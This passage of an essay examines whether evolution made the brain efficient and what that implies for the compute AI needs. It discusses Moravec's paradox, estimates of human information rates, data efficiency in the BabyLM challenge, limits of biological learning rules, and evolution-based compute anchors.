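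A defender of the brain's efficiency can reply that if selection could perfect a rod, it could also perfect a circuit. Night vision provides some evidence for this. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) points out that counting photons depends on the retina's wiring as well as on rhodopsin, because the circuit has to preserve a few responses among the noise of hundreds of other cells. Mammals have a special pathway for these signals, with synapses that filter out noise before it adds up. False signals in rods closely match those in people's answers, which suggests that the circuit works very well, as does its input.

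However, rods are unusually easy for selection to improve. Each retina contains about 10^16 copies of rhodopsin, so a mutation in one gene can improve all of them at once. The rod's task has also changed little over hundreds of millions of years, and an animal that sees better at night benefits immediately. The argument from rods is strongest for circuits that share these advantages, such as the repeated circuits of the retina, and much weaker for circuits that depend on many genes and on what an animal learns.

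*E. coli* has had an enormous number of generations to improve, yet it loses about 99% of the available information in shallow gradients. Mattingly and colleagues needed a physical limit to discover this. We have no comparable limit for the number of operations in a thought, and even a perfected neural circuit would still be made of neurons. The success of the rod cell is therefore modest evidence that selection leaves little waste in simple, heavily used circuits, and almost no evidence about how much compute a machine would need to replace them.

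## Is the brain better designed for moving and seeing than for reasoning?

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but much less time to improve human reasoning. The brain may therefore use its neurons efficiently when catching a ball but inefficiently when proving a theorem. If so, a machine could need far less compute than a brain to prove the theorem, but not to catch the ball.

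### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) recalled the results as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could reliably find and move the pieces.

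Moravec described this pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so selection organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those tasks. Nobody finds these skills impressive because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older abilities. He thought people are bad at abstract thought even though it isn't especially hard.

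Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. The computer's speed cancels out when we compare two tasks, so these figures imply that the brain's methods suit perception about 10^12 times better than arithmetic. The earlier comparison between multiplying numbers and recognising a face gave a similar gap, though both estimates are rough.

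He also estimated how much compute a machine would need to match the brain. He compared the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer-vision programs, and concluded that a computer would need 10^9 operations a second to do the retina's work. He then scaled this up to 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But Moravec based his estimate on a circuit he considered extremely efficient. If the circuits people reason with are less efficient, a machine could replace them with fewer operations than this scaling implies.

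### Old, valuable and similar in everyone

A skill's age alone can't explain the pattern, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must greatly help an animal leave offspring. Communicating well is of little use to an animal if others of its species communicate badly, so there was little selection pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop quickly. Seeing and moving are old and valuable, while the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for selection to have optimised it heavily.

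The earlier figures for how fast mutations spread support this. If abstract thought is 100,000 years old, it has existed for about 4,000 generations. A mutation with a 0.1% benefit takes about 9,200 generations to go from very rare to common, so only mutations with larger benefits would have had time to spread that far. But crows and octopuses solve problems too, so this argument applies only to the kinds of reasoning that people don't share with other animals.

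Erdil suggests that low variation between people in a skill is a sign that selection has optimised it. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another with the same training. People judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so a skill that everyone has looks easy.

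Low variation can also mean that a task is easy. Almost everyone can count to ten, and so can the simplest computer. Erdil's sign is therefore useful only for tasks that are hard by some other standard, such as how many operations the best programs need. He treats it as one signal among several.

In December 2024 he used these ideas to predict that AI would take over software engineering, novel-writing, and abstract reasoning in mathematics and science before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

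### Multiplying two ten-digit numbers

Arithmetic with large numbers is neither an old skill nor one that helped our distant ancestors survive. To multiply two ten-digit numbers by the school method, a person multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other, which makes 100 digit products, and then adds up the results. Suppose someone can do this mentally in ten minutes. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second, their brain performs

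10^15 × 600 = 6 × 10^17

operations in that time, or 6 × 10^15 for each digit product.

Most of the brain is busy with other things. If only 5% of its operations go to the calculation, as in the earlier example, each digit product still uses 3 × 10^14. Not all of those go to multiplying digits, since the person takes six seconds per product but recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 takes about a second. Much of the remaining effort probably goes into remembering the partial results, which a computer stores with almost no work.

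The ratio also doesn't show that neurons are bad at multiplying. A ten-digit number takes 34 bits. A standard circuit for multiplying two such numbers has 34² = 1,156 gates that each multiply two bits, and about as many small adders. One idealised neuron with a suitable threshold could replace each gate, and two could replace each adder. About 3,400 neurons with a total of 10,000 synapses could therefore do the multiplication in roughly a second, if they made no errors.

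Real neurons make errors, and von Neumann's scheme might need about 30,000 noisy neurons to replace each of these. That would raise the total to about 3 × 10^8 synaptic operations, still 100 million times fewer than the 3 × 10^16 that the person's brain uses for the task. Most of the brain's inefficiency at arithmetic is therefore in C / C_lim in the earlier formula. Neurons could multiply well, but the circuit never evolved because our ancestors didn't need it.

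### Ten bits a second

Conscious behaviour is also very slow compared with the senses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed almost a century of experiments and estimated that people produce about 10 bits of information a second, while their senses take in about a billion.

They count only differences that matter to a task. Pressing a different key changes what a typist writes, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. If A is the person's next action and C is everything relevant that came before it, including the task, the information in the action is

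I = H(A) − H(A|C).

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows C. When a person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

| Activity | What Zheng and Meister count | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 10 |
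| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |

Slow finger movements can't explain these rates, because people hardly need to move when they inspect a cube or memorise cards. Each cone in the retina can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. The senses therefore supply about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses.

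Zheng and Meister can't explain why the brain needs so many neurons to produce so few bits. A simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions. A fruit fly flies, finds food and mates with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and choose, has enough for 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain uses so many neurons to cope with noise, although Meister had suggested this reason to Carlsmith. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with little overlap, so at least that part of the nervous system has few spare copies.

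They suggest that human thought reuses circuits that evolved for navigation. The first animals with nervous systems probably steered towards food or away from danger, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. People may have inherited this restriction and so can follow only one train of thought at a time. Memory champions often imagine walking a familiar route and placing the items they want to remember along it. If this account is right, people reason with circuits designed for another job, as Moravec's explanation would predict.

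But the low rate doesn't mean that thinking takes little computation. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. A program that examines 180 million positions in the same time to choose its move also produces about 5 bits.

### Does the count leave out movement?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar point about the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few choices a second, but each turn takes precise control of grip, muscles and joints, which the measure leaves out. Matt Angle of the brain-implant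 company Paradromics estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits a second. Paradromics has an interest in a high figure because it sells a faster connection to the brain. Even 465 bits a second is millions of times less than the eye's capacity.

The comparison is also uneven because the sensory figure includes everything the cones could transmit, useful or not, while the behavioural figure includes only what a task requires. Estimates of sensory capacity vary as well. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) cites 4.3 × 10^6 bits a second for vision, almost 400 times less than Zheng and Meister's figure. It estimates the capacity for controlling one's own thoughts and decisions at only 3 to 4 bits a second.

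The brain doesn't always work at 10 bits a second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) asked 11 people to use a joystick to follow a target that moved along one dimension. They separated movements that people could predict from corrections in response to surprises. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits a second, and the rate rose with the target's unpredictability. People seem to process more information when a task requires it, at least within this range.

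These objections cast doubt on the factor of 100 million but support Moravec's distinction. If movement carries much more information than conscious choice, the brain handles more information in the skills that natural selection has had longest to improve.

### Is the paradox real?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the claim. To test it, researchers would have to take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Instead, they discuss the tasks they find interesting and ignore those that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

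This selection alone could create the paradox. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. After researchers discard the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

The argument refutes a general rule that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa, but Moravec's evolutionary explanation doesn't depend on that rule. It requires only that the brain wastes far fewer operations on some tasks than on others. A computer takes one operation to multiply two numbers and about 10^9 to recognise a picture, and these figures are the same whichever other tasks researchers choose to study.

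Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate, recent skill. The programs that impressed Moravec in the 1970s used fixed rules to solve narrow puzzles, such as how to stack blocks. Later researchers found that such programs failed on messier problems because they lacked common sense. Reasoning may depend on everything that animal brains evolved to do over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec agreed that reasoning depends on this older knowledge, but he thought machines could reason without much of it.

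Both views could be right about people. If reasoning reuses circuits for seeing and navigating, it benefits from the long evolution that improved them, but it may use them very inefficiently. For example, people do mental arithmetic with memory and attention that evolved for other purposes.

### Reasoning and robotics in late 2026

AI's recent progress has largely followed the order that Erdil predicted, and AI now does very well at research calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the literature and write programs. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day.

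Robots are improving quickly but still fail at simple physical tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, said a humanoid robot used this model and a second one for planning to sort metal brackets at two Mercedes-Benz factories. It reported a 96% success rate, which would mean 40 failures in 1,000 attempts. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

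Results on other tasks were mixed. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox (0% for the previous model), 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table (previously 29%), and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (previously 0%).

Erdil made his prediction before these results, so they are better evidence than examples researchers chose afterwards. But they cover few tasks and can't show that evolution is the reason for the order. Erdil himself thinks the amount of training data matters too, and there is far more text than recorded robot movement.

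The physics results weaken Narayanan's claim that AI could not yet replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research, because AI agents can now do many of the calculations that such research requires. His suggestion that AI may reason poorly where it can't check its answers remains plausible, since Chandra and colleagues chose problems with verifiable answers. They also discuss why AI agents had not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics despite solving such problems well.

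The successes also show that a machine can reason well without being able to move well. A language model has no body, but it can do advanced calculations in physics, evidently without needing a person's physical skills. It may still have absorbed some knowledge of the physical world, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from.

### Compute, data or hardware?

Even if movement takes more compute than reasoning, that is probably not the main reason robots lag behind. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook meals. He estimated that they would need 10^9 operations a second to find their way around, locate objects and control their arms. The V100 chip described earlier performs up to 100,000 times as many, and ten such chips reach Carlsmith's central figure for the whole brain. Either Moravec's estimate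 was much too low or robots lacked something other than compute.

A lack of compute did hold back computer vision. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind modern image recognition by the 1980s, but machines became good at it only around 2012, when researchers began to train large networks on graphics chips. Vision is an old and valuable skill that evolution has highly refined, but machines could still learn it once there was enough compute.

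The remaining gap probably has a different cause, and a lack of suitable training data is more likely than a general shortage of compute. By Erdil's estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more compute than a human brain, both in training and in use. However, a large model may respond too slowly for movements that need quick corrections.

A language model can learn from an enormous amount of text, and programs can check millions of its attempts at proofs or calculations. But text contains little about how hard to grip a mug or how a brush bends, and a physical robot has to try each movement in real time. Moravec proposed that robots practise in simulation, but warned that a good simulator would need to include details such as the force it takes to turn a tap. People learn movements from much less experience than current machines do, so the lack of data handicaps a robot more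 than a child.

Jiang argues that skilled movement also depends heavily on the body, whose muscles, joints and senses continually respond to each other and to the surroundings. A robot with a clumsy hand and little sense of touch may fail even with a perfect control program, or may need extra computation to compensate. Erdil likewise counts the eyes and ears as part of what selection optimised. Part of a person's advantage at fixing a car comes from having good hands, so the whole advantage can't be evidence of efficient neural circuits.

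## Did evolution find learning methods that machines cannot easily match?

People learn most skills from much less experience than machines do. The comparison is clearest for language, because researchers can count words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that children encounter 10 million to 100 million words by adolescence. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, assumes 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A token is the unit of text that language models process, usually a word or part of one. Patel says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion is about 100,000 times the high estimate of 100 million words for a child. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate.

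These ratios overstate the difference at equal skill, because a leading model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages, and much law and medicine. Children also get sights, sounds and answers to their questions along with the words.

The claim that evolution found a special way of learning could mean that the brain's method is better than current machine methods, that such a method is hard to find, or that machines need it to match people. The first could be true without the others, because a better method might be easy to find, and a machine that can read ten trillion words may not need a method that works with a hundred million.

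### What a machine learns from a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, gives machines about as many words as a child gets. Models train on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. Since 2025, the rules have also limited repetition to the equivalent of about ten readings of the whole collection. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that when the competition started, language models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a child and still did worse than people on many tests.

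Small models have since become good at grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But all entries scored below people on a set of language understanding tests, and they couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the circuits for learning from examples in a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the budget.

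A model produced by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, led the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, before the final awards. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Qiushi Engine's models with the eight best entries from other teams. The table gives the range of scores among these ten.

| Task | Scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
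| Choose the grammatical sentence | 67% to 73% | 50% |
| Say where things are after someone moves them | 17% to 29% | 20% |
| Judge everyday physical actions | 36% to 41% | 37.5% |

At Patel's rate, 10 million words is only about ten months of listening, which is too little to expect adult understanding. Ordinary networks can still learn much of a language's grammar from few words. They lag most on knowledge that children can get by watching and handling things.

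### Where people's advantage might come from

One explanation is that the brain has better training signals. A language model in training learns mostly from one signal, the error in its prediction of the next token. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain has many signals, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. Steven Byrnes developed a similar idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He thinks most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that produce drives and train the rest.

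Suppose the brainstem has a crude detector for small scuttling things, which triggers fear. The cortex learns to predict the fear, and after a few encounters it can do so from a cobweb or the word "spider", which no inborn detector could recognise. The genome has to specify only the crude detector, so this explanation fits the genome's small size. Shimon Ullman and colleagues (2012) showed that a similar built-in hint works in a machine. Their program treated anything that set another object moving as a probable hand, and from this it learned to recognise hands in videos without labels.

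Children also choose much of their experience. Caroline Rowland, who studies how children learn language, says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that they crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them. Choosing what to learn from can let a learner manage with far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs about 2,000 examples at random positions, but only 10 if it always asks about the middle of the remaining interval. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that people also seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model's initial training is mostly passive.

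Using several senses may also help children learn language. According to ScienceBlog, the framework proposed by Rowland and her colleagues holds that children combine cues from speech, vision, touch and movement. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes an experiment in which a fairly simple network was given dozens of hours of video recorded as one small child explored the world. The network learned to match words such as "ball" and "cat" to pictures more often than not, which suggests that early word learning may need little specialised inborn machinery.

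The competition has so far given these two explanations little support. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model that learned from interaction with a teacher beat the best text-only entries, and no entry that used images beat the organisers' baselines. That could be because a teacher program and captioned photographs are poor substitutes for a child's experience. However, children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be essential.

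Sleep lets a brain use one experience many times. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in the hippocampus that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when the rat slept. According to a well-known theory, the hippocampus stores an event quickly and later replays it to the cortex, mixed with older memories, so the cortex can learn gradually without overwriting what it has already learned. Engineers already use replay. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from it.

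The brain may have learning rules that nobody has worked out. Bittner and colleagues (2017) found that a cell in a mouse's hippocampus can begin to respond to a particular place after a single strong burst of activity there. The burst strengthens inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it. Artificial networks usually change each weight in tiny amounts over many thousands of steps. But this one-shot storage may suit memories of places and events better than general skills, and neuroscientists don't know how widely the brain uses it.

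### What neurons seem unable to do

Machines have advantages of their own, the most important of which may be backpropagation, the method that trains almost all large networks. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output. Suppose a unit j receives an input x through a weight and sends its output to several later units, k, through weights w_k. If δ_k is the error signal at each later unit, then the error signal at j is

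δ_j = f′ × Σ w_k δ_k,

where f′ is how strongly j's output responds to a change in its total input. The method then changes the incoming weight by −η × x × δ_j, where η is a small step size.

This sum uses each weight w_k in the backward direction, but a synapse carries spikes only forwards, and a neuron has no known way to read the strengths of its synapses onto other cells. The neuron would also have to retain a trace of its earlier activity until the error arrived, and keep positive and negative errors separate from its normal signals. Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* states flatly that brains don't learn this way. It describes Hebbian learning, in which two neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together, as closer to how brains learn. Hebbian learning needs only local information, but by itself it doesn't take into account whether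 the result was right.

A brain could also send every synapse the same signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a success, but it would then have to find each synapse's contribution by trial and error. In simple models that vary all the weights at random, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, which would be far too many for a brain with 10^14 synapses.

Approximations to backpropagation may avoid this problem. Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random connections and found that small networks still learned, because their forward weights came to match the feedback weights. Bartunov and colleagues (2018) tested this method and several others on a large set of photographs, and all did much worse than backpropagation. The brain may use a better approximation, but there is no direct evidence that it has a learning rule superior to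 backpropagation.

Neurons also can't share weights between positions. An image-recognition network can apply one filter at a thousand positions and combine what it learns from all of them. If a useful feature appears at one random position in each picture, the shared filter gets an example from every picture, while a brain with a separate circuit for each position would give each circuit only one example per thousand pictures on average. People show signs of this limit, since training someone to spot a pattern in one part of the visual field often helps little elsewhere.

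Eye movements reduce the handicap by giving every part of the retina about 170,000 new views in a 16-hour day, at three movements a second. The handicap also applies more to space than to time. Words reach the ear one after another, so the same synapses can process each of them, much as a language model applies the same weights to every token.

The last limit is that a brain can't copy what it has learned to another brain. Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), because knowledge that depends on particular hardware dies with it. Identical digital models can each study different data and then combine their weight changes, while people have to use language. If a brain stores 10^15 bits, as Cannell estimates, sending them at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second would take about 3 million years, compared with about three hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second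 link between two computers. Speech conveys the most useful ideas rather than every synapse, so teaching is much more effective than this comparison implies, but each student still has to practise.

### More connections and more computation

Hinton argued in 2023 that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He estimated that language models had at most about a trillion connections, 1% of the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Nobody has a good way to count knowledge, and the brain also uses its synapses to see, move and store personal memories. Still, a 100-fold difference in connections is hard to dismiss when comparing factual knowledge.

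His argument also suggests why people need less data than language models. A person lives for a few billion seconds and has 10^14 synapses, or tens of thousands for each second of experience. A model with 10^12 weights trained on 10^13 tokens has only one weight for every ten tokens. The brain therefore has to learn as much as it can from little experience, whereas the model has to fit a lot of experience into few connections. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that larger language models learn more from each token than smaller ones, so some of the brain's data efficiency may come from its size.

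Computation can also replace data. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by age 18. One of the 2025 BabyLM baselines has about 120 million weights and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repetition. At the usual 6 operations per weight per token, its training took about 10^18 operations, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the brain. Even if only 1% of the brain's operations served language, the child would have used thousands of times more computation than the model.

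Engineers have begun to exploit this trade-off. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited models to 200 million tokens and estimated how well they could do with unlimited computation. The best method combined larger models, repeated passes over the data and the averaged predictions of several separately trained networks, and needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. A single network an eighth of the size could keep 83% of the benefit of averaging. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that networks with a combined 18 billion weights learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. This tenfold saving is still far from a factor of 100,000, but Q Labs achieved it within weeks.

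In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that if the brain is near the physical limits, efficient AI will have to be brain-like, and he counts the success of deep learning as support. Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that the artificial networks best at recognising objects also best predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond. However, engineers took the idea of layered networks from the brain, so the two didn't develop independently. Two learners can also reach the same solution from very different amounts of data, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of which one learns more efficiently.

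### Evolution as an outer search

Natural selection may have done some of the learning in advance. Over many generations, it adjusts the wiring, drives and learning rules that an animal starts life with. A language model starts from random weights, so its trillions of training tokens have to make up for what a child inherits. The genome is too small to contain much knowledge, but it could contain a very good way to learn. If so, the brain's learning method would still be better than the model's, and the question would become how hard that method was to find.

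Ajeya Cotra estimated the size of the search in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. She multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons by the computation that all nervous systems did per second:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

This figure, known as the evolution anchor, assumes that engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. The largest training runs of 2025 used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, at least 10^14 times less than the anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a later review found she had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Even if it grew tenfold a year, however, closing the gap would take at least 14 years.

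An earlier estimate is similar but much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, assumed a billion years of evolution with 10^25 neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. They concluded that rerunning that evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The inputs they list give a low end of 10^34 FLOP/s, not 10^31. Over the year, that is about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total.

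An engineer could probably develop intelligence with far fewer operations than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could skip these, and could test a design without running it for a whole lifetime. Each birth or death also provides little information for selection, whereas backpropagation calculates a useful change for every weight. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so their size is highly uncertain.

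The estimate could also be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that it counts the animals' neurons but not the environment they evolved in, which already existed but which an engineer would have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation must be realistic, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature.

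A machine might be able to acquire useful general learning habits without evolution's long search. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model invented sequences of symbols and another learned to predict them. The second model got better at predicting language, images, music and DNA without training on any of them, though this method can't teach a model facts.

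### Was intelligence hard to evolve?

Moravec and others have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in this inference. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve will still live on a planet where it appeared. We would therefore observe that intelligence evolved on our planet whether this was easy or almost impossible. This is an example of an observer selection effect.

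How much this matters depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 people are created (heads) or 1,000 (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

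The fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve under the self-sampling assumption, but it is overwhelming evidence under the self-indication assumption, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little data. The self-indication assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we give this any prior probability above zero.

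Convergent evolution provides evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, despite the selection effect. Our ancestors had to evolve intelligence for us to be here to study it, but octopuses didn't, and they evolved complex learning and tool use separately. Those abilities therefore probably weren't the hardest steps. But octopuses and people inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and evolving neurons could have required extraordinary luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so that step could also have been hard. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

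Progress in AI is better evidence for engineers, because our existence didn't guarantee it. Machines now solve research problems in physics after searches that used a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP. They learned partly from text that evolved minds had written, and they used far more data than a person needs. Their success shows that engineers could find a way to produce advanced reasoning, but not that they can find one that learns from as little data as a child does.

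### Do machines need to learn like people?

On some tasks, machines can already learn from as little data as people do. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days. In 2021 the program EfficientZero learned from two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human tester had, and beat the tester's score on more than half of 26 games. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead. The tester also had the advantage of already knowing about ladders, keys and monsters from life. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple game, people took more than 20 minutes to finish it instead of about 2.

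Robots can also learn some movements quickly. Philipp Wu and colleagues (2022) used a related method to teach a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. Handling unfamiliar objects is much harder. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm by remote control within hours. The arm's hardware is the same when a program controls it, so much of the difference must come from what the person knows and how quickly they adapt.

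Copying a trained model makes data efficiency less important where data is plentiful. A model that trains on 10^13 tokens and then runs as a million copies has used only 10^7 tokens per copy, fewer than most children hear. Copying doesn't help when the data doesn't exist yet. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human AI researchers to rely heavily on the large body of human writing about current methods. If such a system invents a new method, it will have no textbooks or code about that method to learn from, and its weaker data efficiency will slow it down. Forethought suggests that each step might take 50% longer, but expects progress to accelerate anyway because the slowdown would be about the same at every stage.

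## Would a machine free of these constraints need less compute than the brain?

Evolution's limits made the brain worse than it could have been, but a worse brain doesn't necessarily perform unnecessary operations. A thin axon delays a signal, for example, without adding a single synaptic operation. The argument that a machine could do the brain's work with less compute therefore needs three premises:

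1. The brain bears costs that a machine does not, because of limits on its energy, parts, wiring, genome and history.
2. Those costs show up as extra operations.
3. A machine could leave out the extra operations and still do the brain's tasks.

Carlsmith gives a version of this argument as one reason to favour low estimates. He suggests that if we understood the brain's overall design, much of what it does internally might turn out to be easy for a computer, but he doesn't estimate how much this would reduce the compute needed.

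These constraints clearly burden the brain, but it is much less clear that they all add to the number of operations it performs. Where they do, a machine could skip the extra operations only if someone found software that works without them.

### Which limits cost operations?

The table shows what a machine gains when an engineer lifts each limit.

| Limit | Gain in energy, space or time | Effect on operations per task |
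|---|---|---|
| Scarce energy | Fewer units and faster answers | Saves none, and freer signalling adds some |
| Noisy neurons and synapses | Fewer neurons, less energy | Saves between almost none and 99% |
| Slow signals | Faster answers, and one circuit can do many jobs in turn | Saves only where a long sequence of steps does less work in total |
| Bulky wiring | Less space, shorter delays | Probably saves some, but nobody knows how much |
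| Small genome | No need to relearn skills that a machine can copy | May save several-fold where wiring is regular |
| Small skull | Room for more memory | Saves none |
| No redesign from scratch | Free choice of parts and methods | Saves enormously in arithmetic, unknown for most tasks |
| A body to run | Fewer neurons | Saves perhaps a tenth |

Leaving out the cerebellum as well as the body would probably save little extra compute, even though the cerebellum holds about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total. Most of these neurons are tiny and have few synapses, so they add little to a count of synaptic operations. Carlsmith points out that the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Intelligence may not depend heavily on it either, since a few people are born without one and some of them reportedly have near-normal intelligence.

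People can also lose much of the cortex and keep many of their abilities. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the brain to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 such patients, in which IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 who had scores from before and after surgery. The half they lost was usually already diseased, so this doesn't show that half of a healthy brain is unnecessary. Even if it were, leaving it out would only halve the compute.

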